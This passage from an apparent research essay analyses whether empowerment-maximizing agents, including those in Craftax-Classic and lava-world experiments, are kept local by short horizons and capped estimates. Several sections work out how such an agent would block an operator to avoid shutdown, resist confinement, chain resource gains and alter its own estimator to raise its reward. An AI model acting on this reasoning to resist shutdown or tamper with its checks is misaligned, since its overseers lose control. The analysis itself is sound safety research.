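These maps pass the neutrality test, but they are only weak evidence that the agent is driven to acquire the key. Empowerment would be higher near the key even if the key opened nothing, because the agent can take it or leave it there and the image shows which it did. Taking the key removes that choice, so a greedy agent might wait beside the key, like the taxi beside its passenger. Even if the agent did take the key, the maps don't show how long it would keep the key or what it would give up for it.

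Food is a better test because the agent needs it repeatedly. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, the agent lives on a 5 by 5 grid with a food source in each of two opposite corners. It uses one unit of energy per step, even when it stands still, and dies at zero. A meal provides 15 units, and the agent can store up to 30. In one version, each source has a 20% chance per step of running out if it has food, and a 20% chance of refilling if it is empty. The agent must visit a source to learn whether it has food.

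The empowered agent went to one source and stayed near it, exploring only a little. The paper attributes this to the agent's 5-step horizon, since the other source is 8 steps away. Two comparison agents had different objectives and planning horizons of about 100 steps. One, which maximizes the variety of its future actions, travelled between the sources 13.3 times per thousand steps. The other, an active inference agent, mostly stayed by one source despite its long horizon.

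The agent's failure to travel is weak evidence that its short horizon kept it local, because it had no need for a second source. Each source has food half the time, so an agent standing on one has an average of 7.5 units of energy available per step and uses only 1. The agent's interest in food also fails the neutrality test, because its sensor measures its energy. Near food, it can choose whether to end up with more energy or less, which gives it a reason to stay there even when it isn't hungry.

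### SEE in Craftax-Classic

The most extensive evidence so far comes from Craftax-Classic, a much larger world introduced in *Craftax* (2024). It reproduces Crafter, the game from *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021). The player has to find food and water, sleep, fight enemies, and turn raw materials into tools. The player has 17 actions and can see only part of the world.

The game records 22 achievements, which *Learning Achievement Structure for Structured Exploration in Domains with Sparse Reward* (2023) lists. Some are independent, such as drinking and collecting a sapling. Others form chains in which a player needs wood to make a table, a table to make a pickaxe, and a pickaxe to collect stone. These chains are up to eight levels deep, according to *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), and end with collecting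 a diamond.

As in the robot tasks, each episode has two phases. The agent seeks empowered states for 100 steps and then follows a random skill, here for up to 900 steps. The empowerment measure and both policies use a discount factor of 0.95, so the first phase is about five effective horizons long. The agent's networks have memory because it sees only part of the world.

The 12 inventory features in the measure probably correspond to the game's six materials and six tools. Ji and colleagues left out health, hunger and thirst because controlling these would require skills for making the agent less healthy as well as healthier. The agent could still observe everything else on its screen when deciding what to do.

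Ji and colleagues trained the agent with five random seeds and tested each in 128 new worlds. It completed 7 to 8 achievements per episode without any reward for them. In one episode they analyze, the agent collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword during the first phase. From that state, different skills led it to sleep, make a pickaxe, plant a sapling, collect stone, build a furnace or defeat an enemy.

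Ji and colleagues report that the best earlier result for an agent without task rewards was about 5.5 achievements. That result comes from *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026), whose method, C-TeC, outperformed three standard exploration methods in the same game. C-TeC's score is the sum of the success rates for all the achievements, which equals the average number completed per episode.

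The comparison is less even than it looks, however. Ji and colleagues count a billion training steps for each method, but SEE used about 1.9 billion simulator steps, because its settings add 0.9 steps for each counted step to run extra skills from copied states. The two methods also used different learning algorithms. The results show that an agent based on empowerment can do at least as well as a good exploration method, but the difference of about two achievements could have causes other than empowerment.

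### What the agent gathered, made and built

In the first phase, the agent collected materials including wood and saplings, and its estimated empowerment rose over the episode. Ji and colleagues describe the agent as accumulating power in this phase and spending it in the next, when its skills involve using the materials to make tools, mine and build.

Ji and colleagues also found that early in training the agent built a "house" out of plants and crafting tables when enemies appeared at night. They interpret this as defence. But placing a plant or a table also changes the inventory, and the skills earn reward for changing the inventory in recognizable ways, so an agent might surround itself with these objects even without enemies. Running the same skills without enemies would help separate the two explanations, but they don't report such a test. If "early" means the first 30% of training,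 SEE was still using the unnormalized reward, which isn't a lower bound on empowerment.

The main examples of gathering, building and fighting each come from a single seed. For building, Ji and colleagues add images from the other four seeds, so the behaviour wasn't unique to one run. But they selected these episodes, and the images don't show how often the agent built something.

Another agent received a reward of 1 for each step it stayed alive. It learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting, so the crafting wasn't just a by-product of staying alive. The comparison can't show that empowerment was necessary for crafting, though, because only SEE's agent had any incentive to change its inventory. A better comparison would be with an agent rewarded directly for having many kinds of item.

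These results fail the neutrality test because the measure covers only the inventory. The designers decided that the agent should control materials and tools. The agent still had to discover how to get them, but the experiment can't show whether it would have gathered wood if the measure had covered its position or the whole screen.

The achievement count is the wrong measurement for the duration test because the game credits each achievement only the first time it happens in an episode. An agent that uses its only log at once scores the same as one that stores several. Ji and colleagues don't report how many materials the agent kept or for how long. The total of 7 to 8 also includes achievements from the 900-step phase, when the agent was carrying out a skill and no longer seeking empowered states.

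It is harder to judge whether the agent must give up empowerment to gather resources and make tools. Walking to a tree probably doesn't reduce its empowerment, because it has little control over its inventory when there is nothing to collect nearby. But making a tool can reduce it. Suppose the agent is at a crafting table, far from any trees, with two pieces of wood. It can make a sword, a pickaxe, both or neither, and each tool uses one piece. That gives it four possible inventories, or 2 bits of empowerment. Once it has made the sword, it can only make the pickaxe or not, which leaves 1 bit. A third piece of wood would add no empowerment if it had no other use.

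An agent that cared only about immediate control over its inventory might therefore gather wood and never make a sword. SEE's agent made one in the first phase. It may have given up some control for a weapon that would keep it alive later, which would pass the cost test. But it may have given up little because more wood was nearby, or its estimates may have been wrong. The overall rise in the estimate doesn't distinguish these possibilities, because it could hide a small fall at the moment of crafting.

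The chains of achievements also show how an agent with a short horizon could complete a long sequence of tasks. Wood lets the agent make a table, the table lets it make a pickaxe, and the pickaxe lets it mine stone. If each link increases control over the inventory within about 20 steps, the agent can complete the whole chain without valuing the last link at the start. The block world's bridge may have worked in the same way. Such an agent would stop at the first link that took too long or used too many resources.

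### An experiment that varies the horizon

None of these four teams tested how the horizon affects what an agent acquires. Mohamed and Rezende explicitly left the question aside. In the food world, a 10-step horizon would have covered the distance between the sources, but *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* rules it out as too computationally demanding, because it would have required comparing 9.8 million action sequences instead of 3,125 for each of about 94,000 combinations of position, energy and belief. In SEE, the measure and the policy always had the same discount factor.

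A suitable experiment would vary the measurement horizon, the policy's discount factor and the quality of the estimates separately in the same world. For example, a robot could live on a large deterministic grid with fuel at the far end of a narrow passage. Each move would use one unit of fuel, and the robot's sensor would report only its position, so any fuel-seeking would pass the neutrality test. Because the world is deterministic, a program could calculate exact empowerment by counting reachable cells, even over 100 steps. The grid would have to be large enough that the robot couldn't reach every cell within the longest measurement horizon.

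Experimenters could then combine the following settings:

| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| Measurement horizon | 5, 20 and 100 steps |
| Policy | Greedy, or a discount factor of 0.9, 0.95 or 0.99 |
| Empowerment values | Exact, limited to 10 bits, or learned only near the start |
| Length of the passage | 5, 20 and 80 cells |

This gives 108 combinations. In each, the experimenters would record whether the robot fetched the fuel, how much it kept and for how long. They would also calculate how much empowerment it gave up on the way, using the exact values even if the robot used an estimate.

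An experiment would need to vary the settings together, because the effect of one can depend on the others. Suppose the number of cells the robot can reach on open ground is halved. Its true empowerment falls by 1 bit at any horizon. An ideal estimator that compares 1,024 candidates has a ceiling of 10 bits. At a 5-step horizon, where the robot can reach 61 cells, the estimate also falls by about 1 bit. At 100 steps, where it can reach 20,201 cells, the estimate is already close to the ceiling and falls by only about 0.05 bits. A longer horizon could therefore make the robot respond more strongly to its fuel if it uses exact empowerment values, but less strongly if it uses estimates with a ceiling.

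According to the earlier analysis of corridors, raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 should make a robot with exact values accept a passage about ten times as long, provided that the fuel changes a value somewhere on its empowerment map. If the longest passage it accepts instead increases with the measurement horizon and hardly changes with the discount factor, that analysis is missing something important.

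### Survival

Survival differs from other kinds of acquisition because death removes all later control. Even empowerment computed over a short horizon reflects a threat that could kill the agent within that horizon, and the effect is usually large. At the start of Salge and colleagues' third experiment, the estimated number of reachable places ranged from 55 to 65 across the available actions. That is a difference of at most 0.24 bits, so sampling errors could easily change the order of the actions. An action that kills the agent leaves it only one reachable place, or zero bits. This is nearly 6 bits lower, so even a very rough estimator can rank it below the others.

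In that experiment, lava spread across an 8 by 3 world from the corner opposite the agent. It advanced once every five turns, so the agent's 15-step sequences covered three advances. At first the lava hardly affected what the agent did. From about turn 10, more of the sampled sequences ended in lava, so the empowerment estimates fell and the agent began to respond.

Salge and colleagues observed about 50 trials, and no agent died, though the true death rate could still be as high as about 6%. Most agents made an island by placing a block at the level of the lava and standing on it. Some of these islands were a single block, and the agent then did nothing. The next most common solution was to dig a hole, cover it and tunnel underground, leaving the ceiling intact. Other agents stopped the lava with dams and trenches, often using blocks they had already placed for other reasons.

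The agent underground ended up with more empowerment than the one on an island, but when it first dropped into the hole, it estimated very low empowerment for every action. This probably doesn't show that it would give up empowerment now to gain more later, because the lava was closing in and a greedy agent takes the least bad option, as the acrobot did during its swing. Greedy agents reliably found somewhere safe, but most settled where they could do very little.

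Mohamed and Rezende found similar behaviour with a 5-step measure. Their agent used bricks to block flowing lava, both in a corridor and in a maze where it could stay safe only by walling off one of the passages. In a simulation with continuous movement, it learned to escape a predator. When caught, the agent was moved to a random place instead of being killed. This also reduces empowerment, because the agent's final position no longer depends on what it did before it was caught.

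An agent must notice a threat early enough to respond. A greedy agent with an $n$-step measure gets about $n$ steps of warning, and it may die if safety is further away than that. Putting down a block takes only a few steps, so 15 steps of warning were enough. In the food world, every cell is at most 4 steps from a food source, so a 5-step measure always covers the trip to the nearest one. The agent's survival there doesn't show that it could survive if food were 30 steps away, like the charging point in the earlier example.

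In Craftax-Classic, the measure didn't include health, but a dead agent has no control over its inventory. So SEE's agent learned to avoid and kill zombies and skeletons. Enemies are an immediate danger, so a horizon of about 20 steps is enough for an agent to learn to deal with them.

Hunger and thirst would be a harder test because they build up slowly. SEE's agent plans about 20 steps ahead, and its measure covers about 20 more, so it might have roughly 40 steps of warning. If food or water were further away than that, the agent would have to set out before starvation made much difference to its estimates. The achievements that Ji and colleagues name from their example episode include sleeping and defeating an enemy, but not eating or drinking.

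## Whether short horizons and weak estimates keep the drive bounded

Most of the agents in these experiments measured empowerment over 5 to 20 steps, and most relied on estimates instead of exact values. These limits suggest an argument that such agents will never gather resources on a large scale:

1. The measure registers only what the agent can bring about within its measurement horizon.
2. The benefits of large-scale resources lie beyond that horizon.
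3. Learned estimates of empowerment err on the low side and have a ceiling.
4. The agent therefore has no reason to acquire resources over long distances and times.

The claim about what the measure registers is true of the value it gives to any single state, although a step needn't be short. An agent that chooses among long behaviours can look hundreds of moves ahead in a few choices. The rest of the argument is much weaker.

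### Distant resources that work quickly

A distant resource can still be quick to use. Suppose an agent measures its empowerment over 5 steps and stands on open ground, where it has 5.93 bits. A control room far away has 40 lamps, and the agent's sensor reports every lamp. Once the agent is in the room, it can set all the switches in one step, so it has 40 bits even with a one-step horizon.

As in the corridor example, the discount factor then limits the trip, not the measure's 5-step horizon. If the agent gives up 0.3 bits at each step on the way, it will travel up to 92 steps to the control room with a discount factor of 0.95, and up to 471 with 0.99.

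The claim that benefits come too late is more plausible for resources that take a long time to become useful wherever the agent is. If a newly planted forest yields no timber for 500 steps, a 5-step measure gives the agent no reason to plant one for timber. But if a neighbour will swap a vehicle for a newly planted forest, planting has an effect within a few steps, and the agent may plant forests it will never cut down. An agent with a short horizon is therefore likely to pursue slow resources more when it can trade than when it lives alone.

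### A chain of short trips

An agent can also cover a long distance without planning a long trip. Suppose workshops stand in a line, 15 steps apart, and each installs an upgrade that permanently raises the agent's 5-step empowerment by 0.5 bits. Between workshops, the agent's empowerment is 0.3 bits lower than it was at the workshop it left. Its discount factor is 0.95.

Compared with staying where it is, going to the next workshop changes the agent's discounted total by

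$$\frac{-0.3\,(1-0.95^{15})+0.5\times 0.95^{15}}{1-0.95}\approx 1.4\ \text{bits}$$

The trip is worth making. At the next workshop the agent faces the same choice with every value 0.5 bits higher, so it makes another trip. After 10 trips it has gone 150 steps and gained 5 bits, and after 40 it has gone 600 steps and gained 20 bits.

The same agent would refuse a single trip of 150 steps for the same 5 bits. With a penalty of 0.3 bits per step and no gain before the end, the final gain would have to be about 658 bits. So a discount factor of 0.95 limits how far apart the gains can be, but not how far the agent travels in total.

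The agent will cross a gap in the chain of at most 19 steps for a single 0.5-bit upgrade. If an endless series of workshops, again 15 steps apart, lies beyond the gap, it will cross up to 22 steps, because crossing also brings the later upgrades closer. A gap of 23 steps stops it permanently if the other side has only more of these workshops.

Such chains are also harder to sustain than they may seem, because empowerment grows with the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes. A gain of 0.5 bits means 41% more outcomes, so 10 upgrades multiply the agent's outcomes by 32 and 40 upgrades multiply them by about a million. If each workshop instead adds a fixed 25 outcomes to the original 61, the first upgrade adds 0.50 bits, the second 0.37 and the third 0.29. A 15-step trip must gain at least 0.35 bits, so the agent stops after two trips. A long chain therefore needs resources whose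 effects multiply. Tools that help make better tools may do this for a while, and so may money that earns a return, but more copies of the same tool do not.

An agent can also travel far without accumulating anything. Suppose there are cans of fuel that each add 0.5 bits of empowerment for 10 steps and then run out. By the earlier calculation, the agent will walk 9 steps to reach one. If the cans are 9 steps apart, it can cross a continent this way, but it will own no more at the end than at the start.

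The greedy agent never leaves the first workshop, because the first step of the trip lowers its empowerment. It can follow a chain only where empowerment rises with every move, as apparently happened when the agent in the block world built its bridge. The discounting agent has to know or be able to predict that the next workshop exists, but it doesn't have to know about the one after that.

### What errors and ceilings do to the chain

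Estimation errors can break the chain at any step. The agent needs a gain of 0.35 bits and the upgrade provides 0.5, so the agent will stay at home if it underestimates the gain by more than 0.15 bits. That is a small error compared with the one in the earlier example, where an agent chose the wrong state and its estimate for the unfamiliar state was 0.51 bits too low.

But the argument for boundedness needs estimates to be low where it matters, and they can also be too high. Unnormalized rewards, untested networks and choosing the highest of many uncertain estimates can all cause this. In a chain, the two kinds of error have asymmetric effects, because overestimates can lead the agent outwards and the steps needed to return then keep it from going back. Suppose a workshop is really 0.1 bits worse than the last one, but the agent overestimates it and makes the trip. When it arrives and discovers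 the mistake, going back would take another 15 steps at reduced empowerment to recover 0.1 bits. That isn't worth it, so the agent stays and considers the next workshop from there.

The ceiling works differently. The following figures are for an ideal estimator that compares 1,024 candidates and therefore can't exceed 10 bits.

| Trips completed | Steps travelled | True empowerment (bits) | True gain from the next trip (bits) | Estimated gain (bits) |
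|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.93 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 120 | 9.93 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 300 | 15.93 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

With exact arithmetic, the agent doesn't stop around the tenth trip, as it seems it should, because the estimated loss from each trip shrinks too. After 20 trips, the agent estimates the true loss of 0.3 bits on the way as about 0.004 bits. The longest trip it will accept falls only from 19 steps to 15, which is still barely long enough for it to continue.

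This differs from the earlier hall of 40 lamps, where the ceiling cut the longest acceptable passage from 206 steps to 11, because a ceiling reduces large gains much more than small ones, and a chain consists of small gains. In practice, noise stops the agent. A learned network is unlikely to detect a difference of 0.005 bits reliably, and past that point the agent's route depends mostly on the network's errors.

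An agent whose estimate has a ceiling also has reason to protect the options that keep it near that ceiling, but little reason to protect any excess. With 40 lamps and a 10-bit ceiling, it has no noticeable reason to look for a forty-first. Losing all 40 would reduce its estimate from 10 bits to zero, so it has a strong reason to prevent that. Losing 28 would reduce the estimate by only 0.24 bits, while losing 36 would reduce it by 6 bits.

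### Threats close at hand

Avoiding shutdown requires much less foresight than acquiring resources on a large scale. An imminent shutdown would cut the agent's empowerment to zero, so even a crude estimate over a short horizon reflects it, as with lava and predators in the earlier experiments. If blocking a door would keep the operator out, a greedy agent has a reason to block it, even if it has no interest in resources. None of those experiments included an operator with an off switch, so extending the result from lava to operators is an inference, though the mathematics is the same in both cases.

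An agent that plans can start earlier. Suppose it has 5.93 bits of empowerment and can prevent a shutdown only by preparing continuously until the moment it is due, which lowers its empowerment by 0.3 bits at each step. The corridor formula applies, with a loss of 5.93 bits replacing the gain of 0.5 bits. At a discount factor of 0.95, the agent will prepare for up to 59 steps, about three times as long as it would travel for an upgrade, and at 0.99 it will prepare for up to 301 steps.

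A shutdown 1,000 steps away gives the 0.95 agent almost no reason to act now, but the agent will reconsider as the date approaches and may still have time to resist. If resistance takes 5 steps, the distant date only postpones the problem. If it takes 200, the agent will let the opportunity pass before it has enough reason to act.

(A pause may not be a threat at all. If the agent's step count stops while it is switched off and it wakes in the same state, its discounted total is unchanged, however long the pause lasts.)

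Confinement is less clear-cut because its effect depends on the size of the room. In an 11 by 11 room, an agent at the centre can reach 61 cells in 5 steps, the same number as on open ground, so locking the door does not reduce its 5-step empowerment. Over 100 steps, the same agent has 6.92 bits of empowerment in the room and 14.30 outside, which gives it a strong reason to keep the door open. A short measurement horizon therefore does little to stop an agent from resisting imminent shutdown, but it can make confinement acceptable to the agent if the room is large enough.

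An agent with a short horizon can still have at least two reasons to acquire resources at long range. Each gain can put the next one within reach, and protection is itself a resource. An agent that faces a new threat every 50 steps always has a reason to keep whatever protects it, even if it never looks more than 60 steps ahead.

### Four limits a designer could set

To try to keep an empowerment-maximizing agent local, a designer could shorten the horizon, lower the discount factor, keep the estimates capped or narrow what the sensor reports.

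| Limit | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement horizon of 5 steps | Interest in resources that never make a difference within 5 steps | Long trips to things that work quickly, chains of gains, and resistance to imminent shutdown |
| Discount factor of 0.95 | How long the agent will put up with reduced empowerment: 19 steps for a lasting 0.5 bits | Trips that cost nothing on the way, chains with short gaps, and up to 59 steps of preparation against shutdown |
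| Estimator ceiling of 10 bits | The attraction of large prizes, and of any gain well above 10 bits | Gains below the ceiling, defence against heavy losses, and wandering caused by errors |
| Sensor that reports only certain lamps | Interest in anything that doesn't affect those lamps | Everything the lamps depend on, such as wiring, electricity and the agent's own survival |

The discount factor comes closest to limiting how far the agent travels, but it only limits trips that require the agent to give up some empowerment along the way. A designer could limit other trips too by subtracting a small fixed penalty from the reward for every move, but the agent would then no longer be maximizing empowerment alone.

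Choosing the sensor is the most selective of the four limits and probably the easiest to misjudge. A designer might consider only the lamps the sensor covers, but the agent's planner will find whatever keeps those lamps working. If the local electricity supply is unreliable, an agent whose sensor covers only 40 lamps has a reason to secure a generator.

Short horizons and weak estimates also interact. A toy with a million settings, all reachable in one step, gives an agent about 20 bits of empowerment. An agent with exact values would still seek more, because control over its own position adds to control over the toy. An agent whose estimates cannot exceed 10 bits would have little reason to pursue almost anything else while it had the toy, but it would be hard to take the toy away.

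All four limits are part of a program that an agent might be able to alter. If the agent evaluates future states by its present measure, it gains nothing from lengthening the horizon or raising the ceiling. But if its reward comes from whatever estimator is running at the time, and its model of the world includes that estimator, increasing the number of candidates from 1,024 to about a million would raise the highest reward from 10 bits to 20. The agent would then have an incentive to acquire the computing power to do this. The agents in the experiments above could not alter their programs, so this is only a possibility.

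### An idealized agent without the limits

Some theorists argue that a sufficiently capable agent would seek power whatever its designer intended. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) makes this claim about empowerment specifically. The paper starts from AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable world it might be in and searches all possible action sequences for the one with the most reward, which no computer could do. Self-AIXI, a variant, replaces the search with learning. It keeps a weighted mixture of policies, $\zeta$, and uses it to predict its own future actions.

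Hayashi and Takahashi add a penalty for the difference between this mixture and the optimal policy $\pi^*$, and interpret the penalty as the gap in a variational bound on empowerment:

$$\underbrace{\mathcal E_k}_{\text{variational empowerment}}=\underbrace{\mathcal I_k}_{\text{empowerment}}-\;\mathbb E\left[\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}D(\pi^*_i\,\|\,\zeta_i)\right]$$

where $k$ is the measurement horizon. As the agent learns, the mixture approaches the optimal policy, the gap closes, and variational empowerment rises. They conclude that a universal agent maximizes empowerment. In their view, it would therefore seek power for its own sake as well as for the reward that power brings.

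The problem with that last step is that closing the gap makes the bound exact in the agent's current state but doesn't move the agent. If a state has 2 bits of empowerment and the gap is 0.5, learning raises the bound from 1.5 bits to 2. A neighbouring state with 5 bits is no more attractive than before. Hayashi and Takahashi get from accurate estimates to power-seeking by adding that earning reward often requires states with more control. This may well be true, but it is the familiar argument that power is useful for other goals, and they wanted to show something further.

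They also state that the idealization assumes that the true world is among the hypotheses the agent considers, that the agent has unlimited computation and memory, and that it can approximate empowerment tractably. They report no experiments. Assuming unlimited computation rules out short horizons and estimation errors, so even a sound proof would be weak evidence about an agent that has them.

### Does almost every goal lead to empowerment?

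According to a broader argument, almost all capable agents come to share the aim of long-run empowerment. If an agent plans far enough ahead, the best plans for most goals begin the same way, by gaining wealth, knowledge and influence. Empowerment measures progress in gaining them. On this view, weak estimates provide no lasting protection, because an estimate bad enough to divert an agent from gaining these things would also make it less capable, and developers would replace it.

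Developers may remove limits that make an agent less useful, but limits don't always have that effect. A 3-step empowerment measure was enough to balance a bicycle, and Ji and colleagues got their results in Craftax-Classic with a measure that covered only the inventory.

Whether plans for different goals really converge is a question that others have tried to settle mathematically. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* defines the power of a state as the average, over many possible goals, of how well an agent could do from there:

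$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb E_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $R$ is a reward function drawn at random, and $V^*_R$ is the total discounted reward from following the best policy for $R$. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the starting state, which the agent can no longer affect. Empowerment counts outcomes at the horizon, whereas POWER includes the reward from every state the agent passes through.

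In the paper's main example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down. Each room has two connected states. The agent can stay in either state in the right-hand room, but only in the lower state in the left-hand room. The table gives the POWER of the shutdown state and of the lower state in each room when rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

| Discount factor | Shut down | Left-hand room | Right-hand room |
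|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Near 1 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

A very short-sighted agent has no reason to distinguish between the rooms, since either lets it choose the better of two next states. Far-sighted agents do better on the right, where they can stay in the better state forever. Every agent does better in either room than shut down, however short-sighted it is. This fits the pattern for empowerment, with shutdown mattering at any horizon and smaller differences in control depending on it. (Empowerment itself never separates the two rooms. From the lower state in either, the agent can end in two states after any number of steps, so it has 1 bit.)

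The paper proves that optimal policies prefer the action that keeps more options open, across most ways of assigning the same rewards to different states. This holds for any discount factor when one set of options contains a copy of the other. Optimal policies also tend to head for larger sets of possible final states, but this result requires a discount factor close to 1.

Being more far-sighted doesn't always strengthen an agent's incentive to gain power. If an agent can move in either direction between two neighbouring states, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most $1-\gamma$, which is 0.05 at a discount factor of 0.95 and 0.01 at 0.99. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) works out the extremes. At a discount factor of 0, in a deterministic world with independent and identically distributed rewards, the action leading to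 the state with the most possible next states gains the most POWER. At a discount factor of 1, staying put gains as much as any other action, because delay carries no penalty and the agent can still go wherever it could have gone. Empowerment saturates at long horizons for the same reason.

### From most goals to a particular agent

These theorems concern agents with unknown goals, but an empowerment maximizer's goal is known. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises a general form of this difficulty. An agent that values being shut down at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut itself down. Most ways of reassigning those values among the states would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it has. Counting the reassignments would be informative only if the agent could easily have ended up with any of them, and Thorstad doubts this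 of agents that learn their values from reasonable training.

Thorstad also separates three claims that discussions of power-seeking often merge: power is useful for many goals, many agents will pursue it, and they will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. He argues that existing proofs don't establish the last claim. In his view, the passage in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* that comes closest to it is a conjecture that optimal policies with a discount factor near 1 tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. The conjecture does not cover an agent with a discount factor of 0.95.

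An empowerment maximizer pursues power by construction, so the only open question is how much power it will pursue. Thorstad explains restraint by the fact that agents have several values. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An agent whose only reward is empowerment has no such competing values, so any restraint must come from the difficulty of reaching states with more empowerment, the length of its horizons, the errors in its estimates or the limits of its sensor.

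Thorstad also describes a trap that suits this agent particularly well. In place of an off state, the designer offers Dreamland, a large network of harmless states such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step but can never leave the network. By the theorem about options, most reward functions would favour going in. Thorstad argues that either designers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, in which case the number of available states was never a good guide to its behaviour.

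An empowerment maximizer has no such way out, because its measure counts distinguishable states. With 1,024 states and a sensor that reports them, Dreamland provides 10 bits at any horizon. An agent with 5.93 bits on the open grid would enter it, but one with a 100-step measure and 14.30 bits would not. A trap of this kind can therefore be small if the measurement horizon is short, but the designer has to make it bigger as the horizon grows. The agent would also have to find the trap before it found something better.

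### How much power predicts

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea that power attracts agents with many different goals. He describes a situation by the set of lotteries available in it, where a lottery gives the probability of each final outcome. One situation confers more power than another if its set of lotteries is larger in some definite sense.

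An agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the larger set if it contains the smaller one and more. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1 and will take some risk to get it. Survival nearly always meets the first condition, since a living agent can usually imitate a dead one by doing nothing. Resources that help with every goal meet the second, though Tarsney says this requires a good deal of idealization.

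Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations can predict what agents with random goals will prefer. His proof compares the power to rule out one outcome with the power to make one outcome more likely. With four possible outcomes, an agent that rules one out gets each of the other three with probability 1/3. An agent that favours one gets it with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/6.

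The table compares empowerment with the expected value of each power to two agents. The easy-to-please agent is content with any outcome but one, and the hard-to-please agent cares about only one outcome.

| Power | Empowerment (bits) | Value to the easily pleased agent | Value to the demanding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Favour one outcome | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

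Empowerment ranks every option, and the option that rules out an outcome ranks highest. The demanding agent prefers the other option, although that option has only half the empowerment. So empowerment can't be the common path towards all goals, even when it is computed exactly. It is a particular preference that agrees with many goals much of the time.

Tarsney expects the theory's predictions to be most reliable when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, which means being able to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power makes almost any goal easier to achieve. He thinks the theory may predict relatively little in a world with many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options.

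His framework attaches value only to final outcomes, so waiting doesn't reduce value unless the outcomes themselves include the delay. Discounting, however, limits how far an empowerment maximizer will go for complete control. The control room, with its 40 lamps, gives complete control over a world with $2^{40}$ outcomes. At a discount factor of 0.95, the agent will make a sacrifice to reach it only if the trip takes at most 92 steps. For a world with $2^{1000}$ outcomes, the limit would be 158 steps. If there are workshops along the way, the agent may complete an even longer trip without the final prize ever influencing its choices.
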